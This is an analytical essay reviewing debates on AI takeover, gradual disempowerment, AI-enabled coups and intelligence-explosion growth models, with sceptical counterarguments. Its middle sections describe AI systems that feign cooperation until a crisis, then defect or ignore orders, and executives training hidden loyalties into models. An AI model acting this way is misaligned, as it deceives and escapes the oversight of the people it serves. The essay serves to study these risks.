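Most critics accept that AI could make labour less valuable, but they doubt that everyone would lose power as a result. People would still own the AI companies and hold public office. If AI systems did what these people asked, the owners could still spend their profits as they liked, and voters could still vote out a government that neglected them. In LessWrong's discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic asked "how did the shareholders lose their purchasing power?" and why no politician would win an election by promising to stop.

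One of the paper's authors answered that owners' control is already loose. He wrote that he has little idea what the companies he holds shares in are doing, and that he suspects many chief executives don't understand most of what goes on in their own firms. The critic agreed, but noted that companies still act mostly in their shareholders' interests, which is why people are happy to buy shares. The critic seems right about ordinary conditions, but ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. People who live entirely on dividends, unlike workers, can't earn more if they lose their savings.

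Formal authority can also outlast real authority. British tax officials still collect revenue in the name of the King, who has no say in how much they take or how the government spends it. Voters and shareholders may one day be in the same position. But English kings lost their power through open conflict rather than a series of small administrative changes. Charles I fought a war against Parliament and was executed in 1649, and James II fled an invading army in 1688. If this is the right precedent, people would notice that they were losing power and fight over it, which would look more like a takeover.

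Other critics say the account depends on a failure it doesn't specify. They argue that a faithful AI adviser would warn its owner that she was losing influence and tell her what to do about it. So either the advisers are misaligned, or a few people have used AI to take power from the rest, and both are already familiar risks. Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI at the research organisation Forethought, makes this kind of argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He guesses that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. He also suggests that society could deal with the problems as they appear.

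The reply is that good advice to each party doesn't guarantee a good result for all of them. Two countries in an arms race might each have an honest AI adviser that correctly says its country is safer automating its army as long as the other does. More capable advisers might find a treaty that both sides could verify, or they might find more ways to cheat on one. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. Individuals could make similar mistakes on their own. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", by which he meant that an AI that satisfies people's preferences won't supply wisdom they lack. If someone prefers comfort now to influence in thirty years, an obedient system will help her get the comfort.

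These replies make it believable that most people could lose influence without any AI system disobeying. They explain much less well why the richest owners and the most powerful officials would lose theirs too. The critic on LessWrong asked for a simple story, plausible at each step, that ends with AI systems pursuing values no human holds, and not just with a few very rich people. The author who replied conceded that the paper says too little about how gradual disempowerment relates to takeover. He wrote that gradual disempowerment interests him partly because it makes a takeover more likely.

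In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher and sociologist Jedlička (2026) objects instead that the gradual accounts leave out people who fight back. In these accounts, every feedback loop makes matters worse. But workers have often organised against disruptive machines. English textile workers smashed looms in 1811–12, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, and Jedlička thinks this may help them organise. He also expects countries to diverge rather than decline uniformly, since the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government controls companies more tightly.

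Jedlička is surely right that a forecast with no opposition is unrealistic. It is less clear whether the opposition would succeed. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, and a country that holds back might fall behind one that doesn't. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while institutions still depend on people. It may well come early, since Jedlička argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

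### Christiano's two scenarios

An older account, *What failure looks like* (2019) by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, does specify the failure. It tells two stories about what he expects if people build very capable AI that is misaligned. Neither story involves a single system plotting its way to power, the way Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*.

The first is about measurement. Machine learning works by trying many things and keeping whatever scores well, so it is best at goals that people can score quickly. It is easier to score a drop in reported crime than to score crime prevention. An automated police force built to reduce crime reports can do so by solving crimes, but also by discouraging complaints and hiding its failures. An investor's advisers can likewise increase her wealth on paper while she loses any real say over how it is used.

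At first people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems grew more complicated, choosing measures would become too hard for people alone, so they would hand that job to AI as well. That AI would also be aiming at something easy to measure. Many people would sense that something was wrong, but they would be getting richer, and experts would honestly disagree about whether things were going well. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper" and doubts that there would be any moment at which everyone recognised the failure.

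In the second story, some systems come to seek influence for its own sake. Training might produce them by accident. As in Bostrom's treacherous turn, they would cooperate while waiting for an opportunity, making money for their owners and giving sensible advice. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster might set off so many failures at once that people could not recover, and the systems would have no further reason to cooperate. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang", though he says it could also happen quietly, for example if generals gave an order and found that the automated army ignored it.

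In both stories the AI is misaligned from the start, which answers the critics who ask what went wrong. But it also means the stories don't support the stronger claim that people could lose authority to AI that works as intended. The stories are also less peaceful than they sound. A commenter under *What failure looks like* objected that it leaves readers imagining a world without robot armies. He pointed out that if machines do all the fighting, AI systems that no longer serve people also command a military force that people can't defeat.

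### Handing over on purpose

So far people have given up authority without meaning to. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) argues that leading AI companies are giving it up more deliberately. OpenAI and Anthropic both say openly that they are turning AI development over to AI. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding rose 100-fold in six months. Piper expects the handover as soon as next spring, while the OpenAI statement she quotes sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher.

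She describes what a head of research would do all day if the plan worked. Hundreds of thousands of agents would be improving the next model, and AI-written reports on their progress would arrive faster than the head of research could read them. Two years of work might take two weeks, but the head of research would have only an AI-written summary as evidence of that. There aren't enough people to watch that many agents, so the company would have to rely on AI to report what its AI was doing.

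The quotations in Piper's article show that the companies intend to delegate the work, but not that they intend to give up the power to correct or stop it. Anthropic says it expects its staff to move into oversight. Piper's title overstates what the companies have announced, because loss of control is what she thinks would follow from their plan. Her inference is still reasonable. Chan and colleagues warn that people who take less part in AI research could lose the opportunity and the expertise to catch problems, and that nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to supervise AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark are among the co-authors, so the warning comes partly from inside the companies.

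Davidson argues that handing decisions to AI is not always a loss. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, he writes, and an aligned AI might manage difficult problems much better. It could even increase our effective control by getting us more of what we want, just as a patient gains by letting a surgeon operate.

A patient can find another surgeon, but large-scale delegation to AI might not stay reversible. Christiano explained why in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. If people handed their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they would have nobody else to do it, and the AI workforce would be powerful enough to stop them from taking it back. Being able to undo the first steps is therefore weak evidence that people could undo the later ones.

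### When a few people command the AI

AI could also leave most people subordinate to other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that nobody has ever seized a country alone. A general planning a coup needs officers to pass on his orders, soldiers to carry them out and officials to keep the ministries running. Any of them might refuse or warn somebody. If AI can do their jobs, a very small group could seize power without them, even in an established democracy.

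They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could insist that military AI systems obey him rather than the law. A company executive could train a hidden loyalty into a model, and the army and the civil service might then adopt the model without knowing about the loyalty. Or a small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's and use it to plan, hack and design weapons. In each case the AI does what its master wants. Progress in making AI obedient would therefore help the plotters, unless developers also taught it to refuse illegal orders and let outsiders check that it would.

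Power could also concentrate without an outright coup. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. A group with secret access to the best systems might use them to win over key decision-makers one at a time. A country that feared a rival's progress might strike first. The more of the state a government automates, the fewer people would have to go along with an attempt to seize it. That number would also fall if the treasury no longer depended on taxing wages, so gradual disempowerment could make it easier for a dictator to take power.

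The checks might hold. Chan and colleagues note that powerful AI may spread to many companies and countries before anyone can exploit an advantage, and that some advances could favour defence over attack. Even a vastly superhuman system might have to wait for experiments and supply chains.

The plotters would also be taking a large risk. They would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and they could hardly have people supervising it closely as it did so. A participant in the discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that an attempted human coup would therefore make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself.

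### Comparing the scenarios

Because one scenario can lead to another, the table describes each in its pure form.

| Scenario | Who decides in the end | How fast | Does it require misaligned AI? | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | A misaligned AI system, or several that cooperate | Probably months to a few years after AI automates AI research | Yes | No, once the AI can defeat people and manage without them |
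| Gradual disempowerment | Perhaps nobody in particular, as automated companies and states follow their own incentives | A few years to several decades | Disputed: Kulveit and colleagues say no, while many critics think it needs either that or a seizure of power by people | Yes at first, but less and less as institutions stop needing people |
| Rule by a few | One person or a small group commanding obedient AI | Quickly in a coup, or over years as power concentrates | No | Perhaps, while the rulers still need other people or face rivals with comparable AI |
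| Willing delegation | AI systems, on behalf of the people who chose to rely on them | As fast as companies and governments automate | No, but misaligned AI would make it far more dangerous | Yes, while people can still understand the work and take it back |

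## The case that there will be no explosion and people will stay in charge

People who reject these scenarios disagree with different parts of them. Some doubt that a machine could ever be broadly superior to humans. Some accept that it could, but think it would get there slowly. Others expect people to stay in control however capable AI becomes. One of these views can be right when another is wrong. For example, if superintelligence arrived after sixty years of steady progress, it would have proved possible without arriving suddenly, and people might or might not still be in control.

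In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher Thorstad argues only against a sudden arrival of superintelligence. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence. Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015) also argues against an explosion, because a system can't learn much about the world by rewriting itself. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, rejected the explosion in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. According to the podcast Mindscape, his later view is that language models will never be truly intelligent but that other approaches might produce intelligent machines.

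Kelly rejects the idea of superintelligence because he thinks the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go furthest, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" (quoted in Stephens's post about the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*), reject a fast takeoff, and forecast that control will stay mainly with people and organisations (summarised in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

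| Author | Could AI become superintelligent? | Would it happen suddenly? | Would people lose control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | Grants near-human AI, doubts that it would go vastly further | Very unlikely | Not shown, and hard to show without an explosion |
| Benthall | Leaves this open | Very unlikely | Expects many competing systems, not one in control |
| Chollet | Denies that any intelligence is fully general | No | A separate question from his argument |
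| Kelly | No, because intelligence has no single scale | No | A remote possibility, worth some precautions |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Not in the usual sense, though AI may become very capable | No | No, if institutions build in the right controls |

### Thorstad's doubts about accelerating growth

The "singularity hypothesis", as Thorstad defines it, is that the general intelligence of AI agents grows as they improve themselves, that this growth accelerates for a sustained period, and that it continues until a fundamental break in human history, when agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person control our future.

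An intelligence explosion would require extremely fast growth. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Most models of an explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and intelligence reaches infinity on a definite date. In one of Bostrom's examples, a system doubles its intelligence in 7.5 months, multiplies it by a thousand within 17.9 months and would reach infinity at 18 months.

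Growth like this tends not to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model predicted it would become infinite by 2026. It is now a little over eight billion, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. Anyone who predicts an explosion has to show that growth would stay fast through many rounds of improvement, and rapid growth today doesn't show that.

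Thorstad thinks a claim this unusual needs very strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect growth to slow. One is that good ideas get harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, adjusted for inflation. Chips kept improving at a steady pace from 1971 to 2014 only because the research effort behind each doubling grew about eighteenfold. He argues that putting AI in charge of the research wouldn't remove the problem, because the remaining ideas would be harder for any researcher to find.

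One slow step can also hold up everything else. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. For AI, the slow steps might include mining materials, building chip factories and generating electricity. Physics sets limits too, since transistors in the best circuits are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

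Thorstad's remaining reason is that extra computing power adds little performance. A survey he cites found that in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose only linearly. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers in 2022 would have been about 33 million times as intelligent as those in 1972, and Thorstad doubts that many people believe this.

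Thorstad then turns to the two leading philosophical defences of the hypothesis. Chalmers claims that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that a relatively small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the pattern would last. He adds that Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design. He suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but far worse at designing such machines.

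Bostrom's defence is more detailed. He suggests, for example, that engineers could quickly improve an AI by running it on more hardware or training it on the entire Library of Congress. Thorstad finds such improvements plausible but sees no reason why they would produce a superintelligence. He points out that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and its benefits have been limited. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever software insight might be enough, but Thorstad thinks this restates the hope without giving evidence for it.

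The argument for hyperbolic growth depends on a reading of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bostrom supposes that AI systems have been doubling in capacity every 18 months while people put in roughly constant effort. If so, each unit of effort achieves more as the systems improve, and growth becomes hyperbolic once the systems add their own growing effort. Thorstad answers that the effort was far from constant and that intelligence did not double whenever hardware did. He argues that the same history, read correctly, suggests that improvement gets harder.

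These criticisms succeed against the hypothesis as Thorstad states it, but a dangerous acceleration requires much less than that. In his example of a bottleneck, the work still becomes ten times faster, so a year's progress would take about five weeks, which already counts as an intelligence explosion. He also concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Nobody knows whether the gap between an expert-level AI researcher and a system that could outmanoeuvre governments is that small or spans many orders of magnitude.

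Thorstad's evidence of linear performance also depends on the choice of scale. In the Elo system, which chess uses, every 400 points of advantage multiplies a player's odds against an opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds of beating a given opponent. Thorstad challenged his opponents to produce a measure on which performance has grown exponentially, and the length of coding task that models can complete is now an obvious candidate. But it doesn't measure general intelligence, and the resources devoted to the models grew exponentially over the same years. How far AI could sustain such growth by doing its own research depends on how quickly the returns to that research diminish.

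Thorstad adds that people who predict catastrophe without an explosion need further arguments. If powerful AI arrives slowly, rival projects and governments have time to react. If it isn't overwhelmingly superior, they have to explain how it could destroy humanity or permanently end its prospects, which he thinks even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not do. And if the danger is distant, today's safety work may not apply to the systems that eventually pose it. These points are relevant to Carlsmith's argument, which Thorstad discusses, but less relevant to gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require any AI system to defeat anyone.

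### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Chollet and Kelly object to the idea of intelligence that the argument relies on. In the AI Podcast interview clip *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, Chollet says the explosion depends on an implicit definition of intelligence. In his essay, quoted in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he rejects the idea of a "brain in jar" that can become arbitrarily intelligent whatever its situation. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He adds that children who grow up without human culture don't develop human intelligence at all.

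On this view, much of what people can do comes from language, tools and institutions that no individual invented. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using things such as technology. A woman living today probably has much the same brain as her ancestors of two thousand years ago, yet she can cross an ocean in an afternoon. If civilisation supplies most of our ability, one very clever machine might not achieve much by itself.

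Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. He infers that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yudkowsky, who wrote the reply for MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), answers that "all possible problems" includes worlds where, unlike in ours, the past gives no clue to the future.

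He illustrates this with a coin that may be biased. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is perfect for one sort of coin and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession does better. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so its estimate gradually approaches the coin's actual bias. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives 151/227, or about 67%. A person is more general still, because she would notice if the coin strictly alternated between heads and tails, while Laplace's rule would keep predicting roughly 50%. No method can predict every conceivable sequence, but some work in far more real situations than others.

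This answers the argument from the theorem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the theorem trivial and wrote that the essay had "profoundly annoyed" him. Yudkowsky's answer about culture is less convincing. He points out that AlphaGo Zero surpassed the accumulated human knowledge of Go after three days of playing against itself, and that human civilisation had to teach itself too. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games, none of which is true of medicine or politics. Language models have since provided a better answer. They acquire much of human culture from their training text, which supports Chollet's view that intelligence depends on culture but also shows that machines can absorb it.

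Kelly objects to picturing intelligence as a ladder, with mice near the bottom, humans higher up and AI about to climb past us. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus this way. A squirrel can remember the location of several thousand acorns for years, which no human could do. Kelly expects AI to be equally varied, with hundreds of new kinds of mind that are better than us at some things and worse at others.

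AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers the objection that intelligence has no single scale by comparing it to size, which has none either. The comparison comes from a half-serious paper on whether a machine could ever be larger than a human. It is hard to say whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet obviously is. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

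The argument for a takeover doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. Benthall, although a sceptic, observes that an explosion requires superiority only in the tasks that go into improving intelligence. To win power, a system would also need some of the other abilities that Bostrom lists, such as strategy, social manipulation, hacking and economic productivity. A machine that beat every human organisation at those would be dangerous even if it lacked other human skills. Kelly's point still matters, because skill at one task doesn't guarantee skill at another. If AI became a superb programmer but stayed a poor strategist, improving itself would not lead to a takeover.

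Kelly also suggests that humans might already be near the maximum level of intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more specifically that skilled people are already close to the best possible performance at many real tasks, because those tasks involve so much chance. They contrast these tasks with chess, where computers are far better than people. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

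AI Futures Project agrees that forecasting may have little room for improvement but sees no reason why the limit should be exactly where humans are. Forecasters have improved considerably since the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to identify the best of them. The fastest human runs at about 25 miles an hour, but that isn't a limit on how fast other things can move. This seems right, but the argument doesn't establish how much more persuasive than humans an AI could be. An AI that was twice as persuasive as the best human politician would win many elections but might still be unable to persuade an army to surrender.

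Later systems have made several of Chollet's and Kelly's 2017 claims outdated. Chollet called the AI of the time "hyper specialized", with one program for Go and another for sorting images. Kelly expected that no AI would be general-purpose and that an all-purpose system could never match specialised ones. A single language model can now write software, summarise a contract and discuss a diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor say that such models have made it relatively trivial to develop a translation application, which used to require specialised systems. Kelly also said that the resources going into AI were growing exponentially but its performance was not. That is no longer true if performance is measured by the length of the tasks AI can complete. He was right that no single machine beats an average person at everything, though today this is most obvious in physical work.

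His best point, which has aged well, is his criticism of "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can work out how cells age just by thinking, because the experiments take as long as the cells take to age, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider. This limits AI research less than biology, because AI experiments run on computers. But a superintelligence that wanted new medicines or weapons would still have to test them.

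### Learning needs data as well as algorithms

Benthall tries to make the need for evidence precise. Prediction is a central part of intelligence, he argues, so a system can't become much more intelligent unless it gets better at predicting. He models a predictor with Bayes' theorem:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here P(H), the prior, is how probable the system thought a hypothesis was before it saw any data, and P(H|D) is how probable it should think it afterwards. A system could improve its predictions in four ways:

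- It could calculate more accurately, until its calculations were perfect.
- It could calculate faster, until it reached the limits of its hardware.
- It could start from a better prior, but only by luck, since any change that evidence justified would count as learning from data.
- It could get better data, which has no fixed limit but has to come from outside the system.

A program that only rewrote its own code would therefore run out of improvements. To keep improving, it would need more hardware and data, and if these became harder to get as it grew, its intelligence might increase only linearly. So Benthall thinks policymakers should focus more on who controls data and computing hardware than on clever algorithms. He admits that the argument isn't decisive.

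A limit on what AI can learn from the available data matters only if it is close. Perfect use of that data might be far beyond anything humans manage, and humans use data much better than AI does. The AI Futures Project gives the example of driving. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, while some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. The comparison is a little unfair, since teenagers have years of experience of the world before their first lesson, but it suggests that better algorithms could learn much more from the same hours of driving.

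AI companies also have no reason to cut their systems off from new data. ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and AI systems can generate their own training problems. Benthall's argument is strong against a lone program that edits itself without outside data, but much weaker against a company whose agents run experiments on thousands of chips.

### Capability, power and slow adoption

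Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument could hold even if AI research accelerated greatly. They say that AI affects the world through its use, so faster progress in the laboratory would not directly produce faster change outside it. They think power, the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters, and a highly capable system may have little of it. For example, a tax adviser may know exactly how her client should invest, but she can't move his money until he signs the form. They expect much of human work to consist of directing and checking AI in this way, so people would remain necessary and in charge.

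"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI's effects to those of the Industrial Revolution, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. The word still worries some readers who like the argument, including a "deeply sympathetic" writer in Prospect and a legal scholar on Jotwell who expects people to misread it. The scholar also notes that the argument doesn't cover laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

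Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology* distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, and the spread of those products through society. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. The spread begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, but people take longer to change how they work. Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products because a model's good test score doesn't show that anyone will find a product built on it useful.

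The gap can be wide in hospitals. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developers' tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that he has withdrawn the prediction, and that the Mayo Clinic has since put more than 250 AI models to use, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

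AI Futures Project replies that cautious institutions don't determine how fast AI is adopted. While hospitals deliberated over sepsis software, doctors started using ChatGPT on their own, and one study found that 76% had used it for clinical decisions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures show how quickly people will try a convenient tool, but not that doctors or lawyers have handed over their decisions to it.

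The more serious reply is that an intelligence explosion could begin inside a few AI companies, which face little regulation, understand the technology better than anyone and can use a new model before the public has heard of it. Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that within a year or two each leading laboratory will have an effective workforce of tens of thousands, then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. The trials in which AI has attempted research papers help in judging that forecast, but slow adoption in hospitals gives no reason to doubt it.

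An intelligence explosion inside a laboratory would still have to affect the world outside. If AI systems gain power only when people grant it, slow adoption limits them, as Narayanan and Kapoor say. But a misaligned system would not have to wait for permission if it could break into other computers or win over the people around it. Distinguishing capability from power is useful because people who predict a takeover have to explain how a capable system would gain power. The distinction doesn't rule out such an explanation.

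AI could also gain power less visibly, in a way Narayanan himself seems to describe. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said in an interview that chief executives might one day defer to AI on most of the big decisions in running a company. The post asks how such a technology could be normal. Such deference is how gradual disempowerment begins. It also raises a problem for the claim that people would stay in charge, because an executive who approves whatever the system recommends may have little more than formal authority.

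### Control without trusting the system

Narayanan and Kapoor think safety should depend on limiting what an AI can do rather than on giving it good values. Companies could audit a system before and during its use, and monitor it so that a person can step in when it behaves unexpectedly. They could also give it access only to what its task requires, a standard rule in cybersecurity. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the best protection against fraudulent emails is a combination of filters, browser warnings and trained staff, rather than a word processor that refuses to write them.

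AI Futures Project accepts much of this for systems near human level. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, restrictions on a misaligned system help people to catch it. But the project doubts that the same measures would work against a far more capable one. It cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, in which a good password keeps out ordinary criminals, but Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, will find another way to get your data if it wants it. Besides securing their computers, intelligence agencies therefore try to make sure that their own staff aren't working for the enemy. The equivalent for AI is making its goals trustworthy.

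Narayanan and Kapoor's controls look sensible for AI that people can still understand and outnumber, and even imperfect controls would give people more time. The comparison with Mossad assumes that AI will be vastly superhuman, which the sceptics deny. So the two sides disagree about control because they disagree about how capable AI will become.

They also disagree about what to do in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They favour policies that reduce such uncertainty and make society more resilient.

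AI Futures Project thinks the category encourages people to treat an uncertain danger as no danger. In early March 2020, some commentators considered a Covid pandemic too speculative to worry about because it depended on assumptions that nobody had yet proved. The example is selective, since many alarms come to nothing. But the asteroid comparison is not very reassuring, because astronomers had years to measure the asteroid's path before it could arrive, and nobody knows whether researchers will have that long to study misalignment.

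## Whether self-improvement compounds or fades

Thorstad and the people he criticises agree that good ideas get harder to find as a field matures. They disagree about whether AI researchers could multiply fast enough to make up for it. Several recent papers apply an economic model to AI that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. The model shows which quantities matter and need to be measured, but it can't settle the disagreement by itself.

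### The growth model

The central equation is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, the same chips do twice as much work of the same quality. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which research improves A. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. Twice as many people working at once usually get less than twice as much done, because some of them try the same things. With λ = 0.75, doubling the workforce raises output by about 68%, since 2^0.75 ≈ 1.68.

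The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the software improves. If β were zero, a team of fixed size would improve the software by the same percentage every year. With β = 0.5, the team's yearly percentage gain falls by 29% each time the software's efficiency doubles, so each doubling takes 41% longer than the last.

This changes once AI does all the research. Let C be the computing power available for running AI researchers. Then L = C × A, because doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting this into the equation gives:

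dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If nobody adds chips, so that C stays the same, each doubling of A still makes ideas harder to find but also doubles the workforce. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 1.68 and the harder ideas multiply it by 0.71, so software improves about 19% faster than before. Progress speeds up whenever λ is larger than β.

The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β. This is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and it is 1.5 in the example. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Ord instead uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, which would be 1.25 here. Both versions cross 1 when λ = β, but otherwise they usually have different values.

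The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes six months and β is 0.5. All times are in months.

| | λ = 0.75 (r = 1.5) | λ = 0.75, but no doubling can take less than three months | λ = 0.4 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second doubling | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Fifth doubling | 3.0 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Tenth doubling | 1.3 | 3.0 | 11.2 |
| First ten together | 31 | 37 | 84 |

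In the first case, each doubling takes about 84% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 38 months, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency. Hardly anyone expects that to happen, since something the equation leaves out, such as the physical limits of chips, would prevent it.

In the second case, growth speeds up for four doublings, which take 19 months. After that, efficiency doubles every three months, which is a sixteenfold rise each year, so growth is exponential but no longer speeds up.

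In the third case λ is smaller than β, and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last. This is what people mean when they say self-improvement would fade, but the software still becomes a thousand times more efficient in seven years.

The third case also leaves out the jump when AI takes over from people. Suppose the switch multiplied the research workforce by 100 overnight. With λ = 0.4, progress would become about six times as fast. It would then slow by 7% with each doubling and take nearly six years to fall back to its old pace, unless the software reached some limit sooner, as it probably would. So r matters a great deal, but an r below 1 doesn't rule out a dangerous burst of progress. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat the initial jump and the distance to the limits as separate factors. They estimate a 60% chance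 that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of progress, at the current pace, into one year.

All of this concerns efficiency, though, not intelligence. Doubling A in this model gives a company twice as many AI researchers of the same ability, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He regards the model as a lower bound because AI could also work on making itself cleverer. But the argument for a takeover depends on a system cleverer than people, and nobody has a good model of how intelligence would grow.

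### Growth faster than exponential, without infinity

In the equation above, any r greater than 1 produces a vertical asymptote, a definite date on which efficiency becomes infinite. Writers on the subject often call this a singularity. Ord argues that the asymptote mostly reflects the form of the equation, and that growth can be faster than exponential without one.

If dA/dt is proportional to A × log(A) instead of to a power of A, growth outpaces any exponential, yet A is finite on every date. This could happen if the number of AI researchers is proportional to A and each one becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, because they can use each other's results. Ord admits that such growth is a narrow exception as long as the model treats improvement as continuous. It becomes the normal case once the model includes the generation time, which is how long one round of self-improvement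 takes.

In a continuous equation, every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. In practice, a company has to finish building a successor before the successor can do any research. If building one always takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many generations fit in before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total improvement by that date is also finite.

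Improvements can still add up to a lot if every generation takes the same time. If each takes three months, and the first is twice as good as its predecessor, the second four times, the third 16 times and the fourth 256 times, then after a year the AI is more than 32,000 times as good as it was at the start. Growth is still speeding up, but there is no date at which the AI's ability would become infinite.

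An asymptote requires the generation time to approach zero quickly. If the first generation takes six months, the second three, the third one and a half and so on, infinitely many generations fit into a year. If the second takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, the fourth a quarter as long and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote. Ord proves that an asymptote occurs exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Even a system that gained a little less each time could therefore reach infinity if its generations shortened fast enough.

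Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. The fastest loops, such as an agent redesigning its own harness, change only a small part of the system, and the gains would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same.

He therefore suggests that an explosion might have several phases. Progress would speed up as AI replaced human researchers and the generation time fell. Once the generation time reached its minimum, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, as in the second case in the table. Finally, it would level off, perhaps at the limits of the available training data or of neural networks, which could be well below the limits of intelligence.

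This is little reassurance, because even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous, as Ord points out. His result matters more for interpreting evidence. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would be faster than exponential, but this would not show that an asymptote was coming. Some measures can also go to infinity harmlessly. METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, would become infinite if a system stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind.

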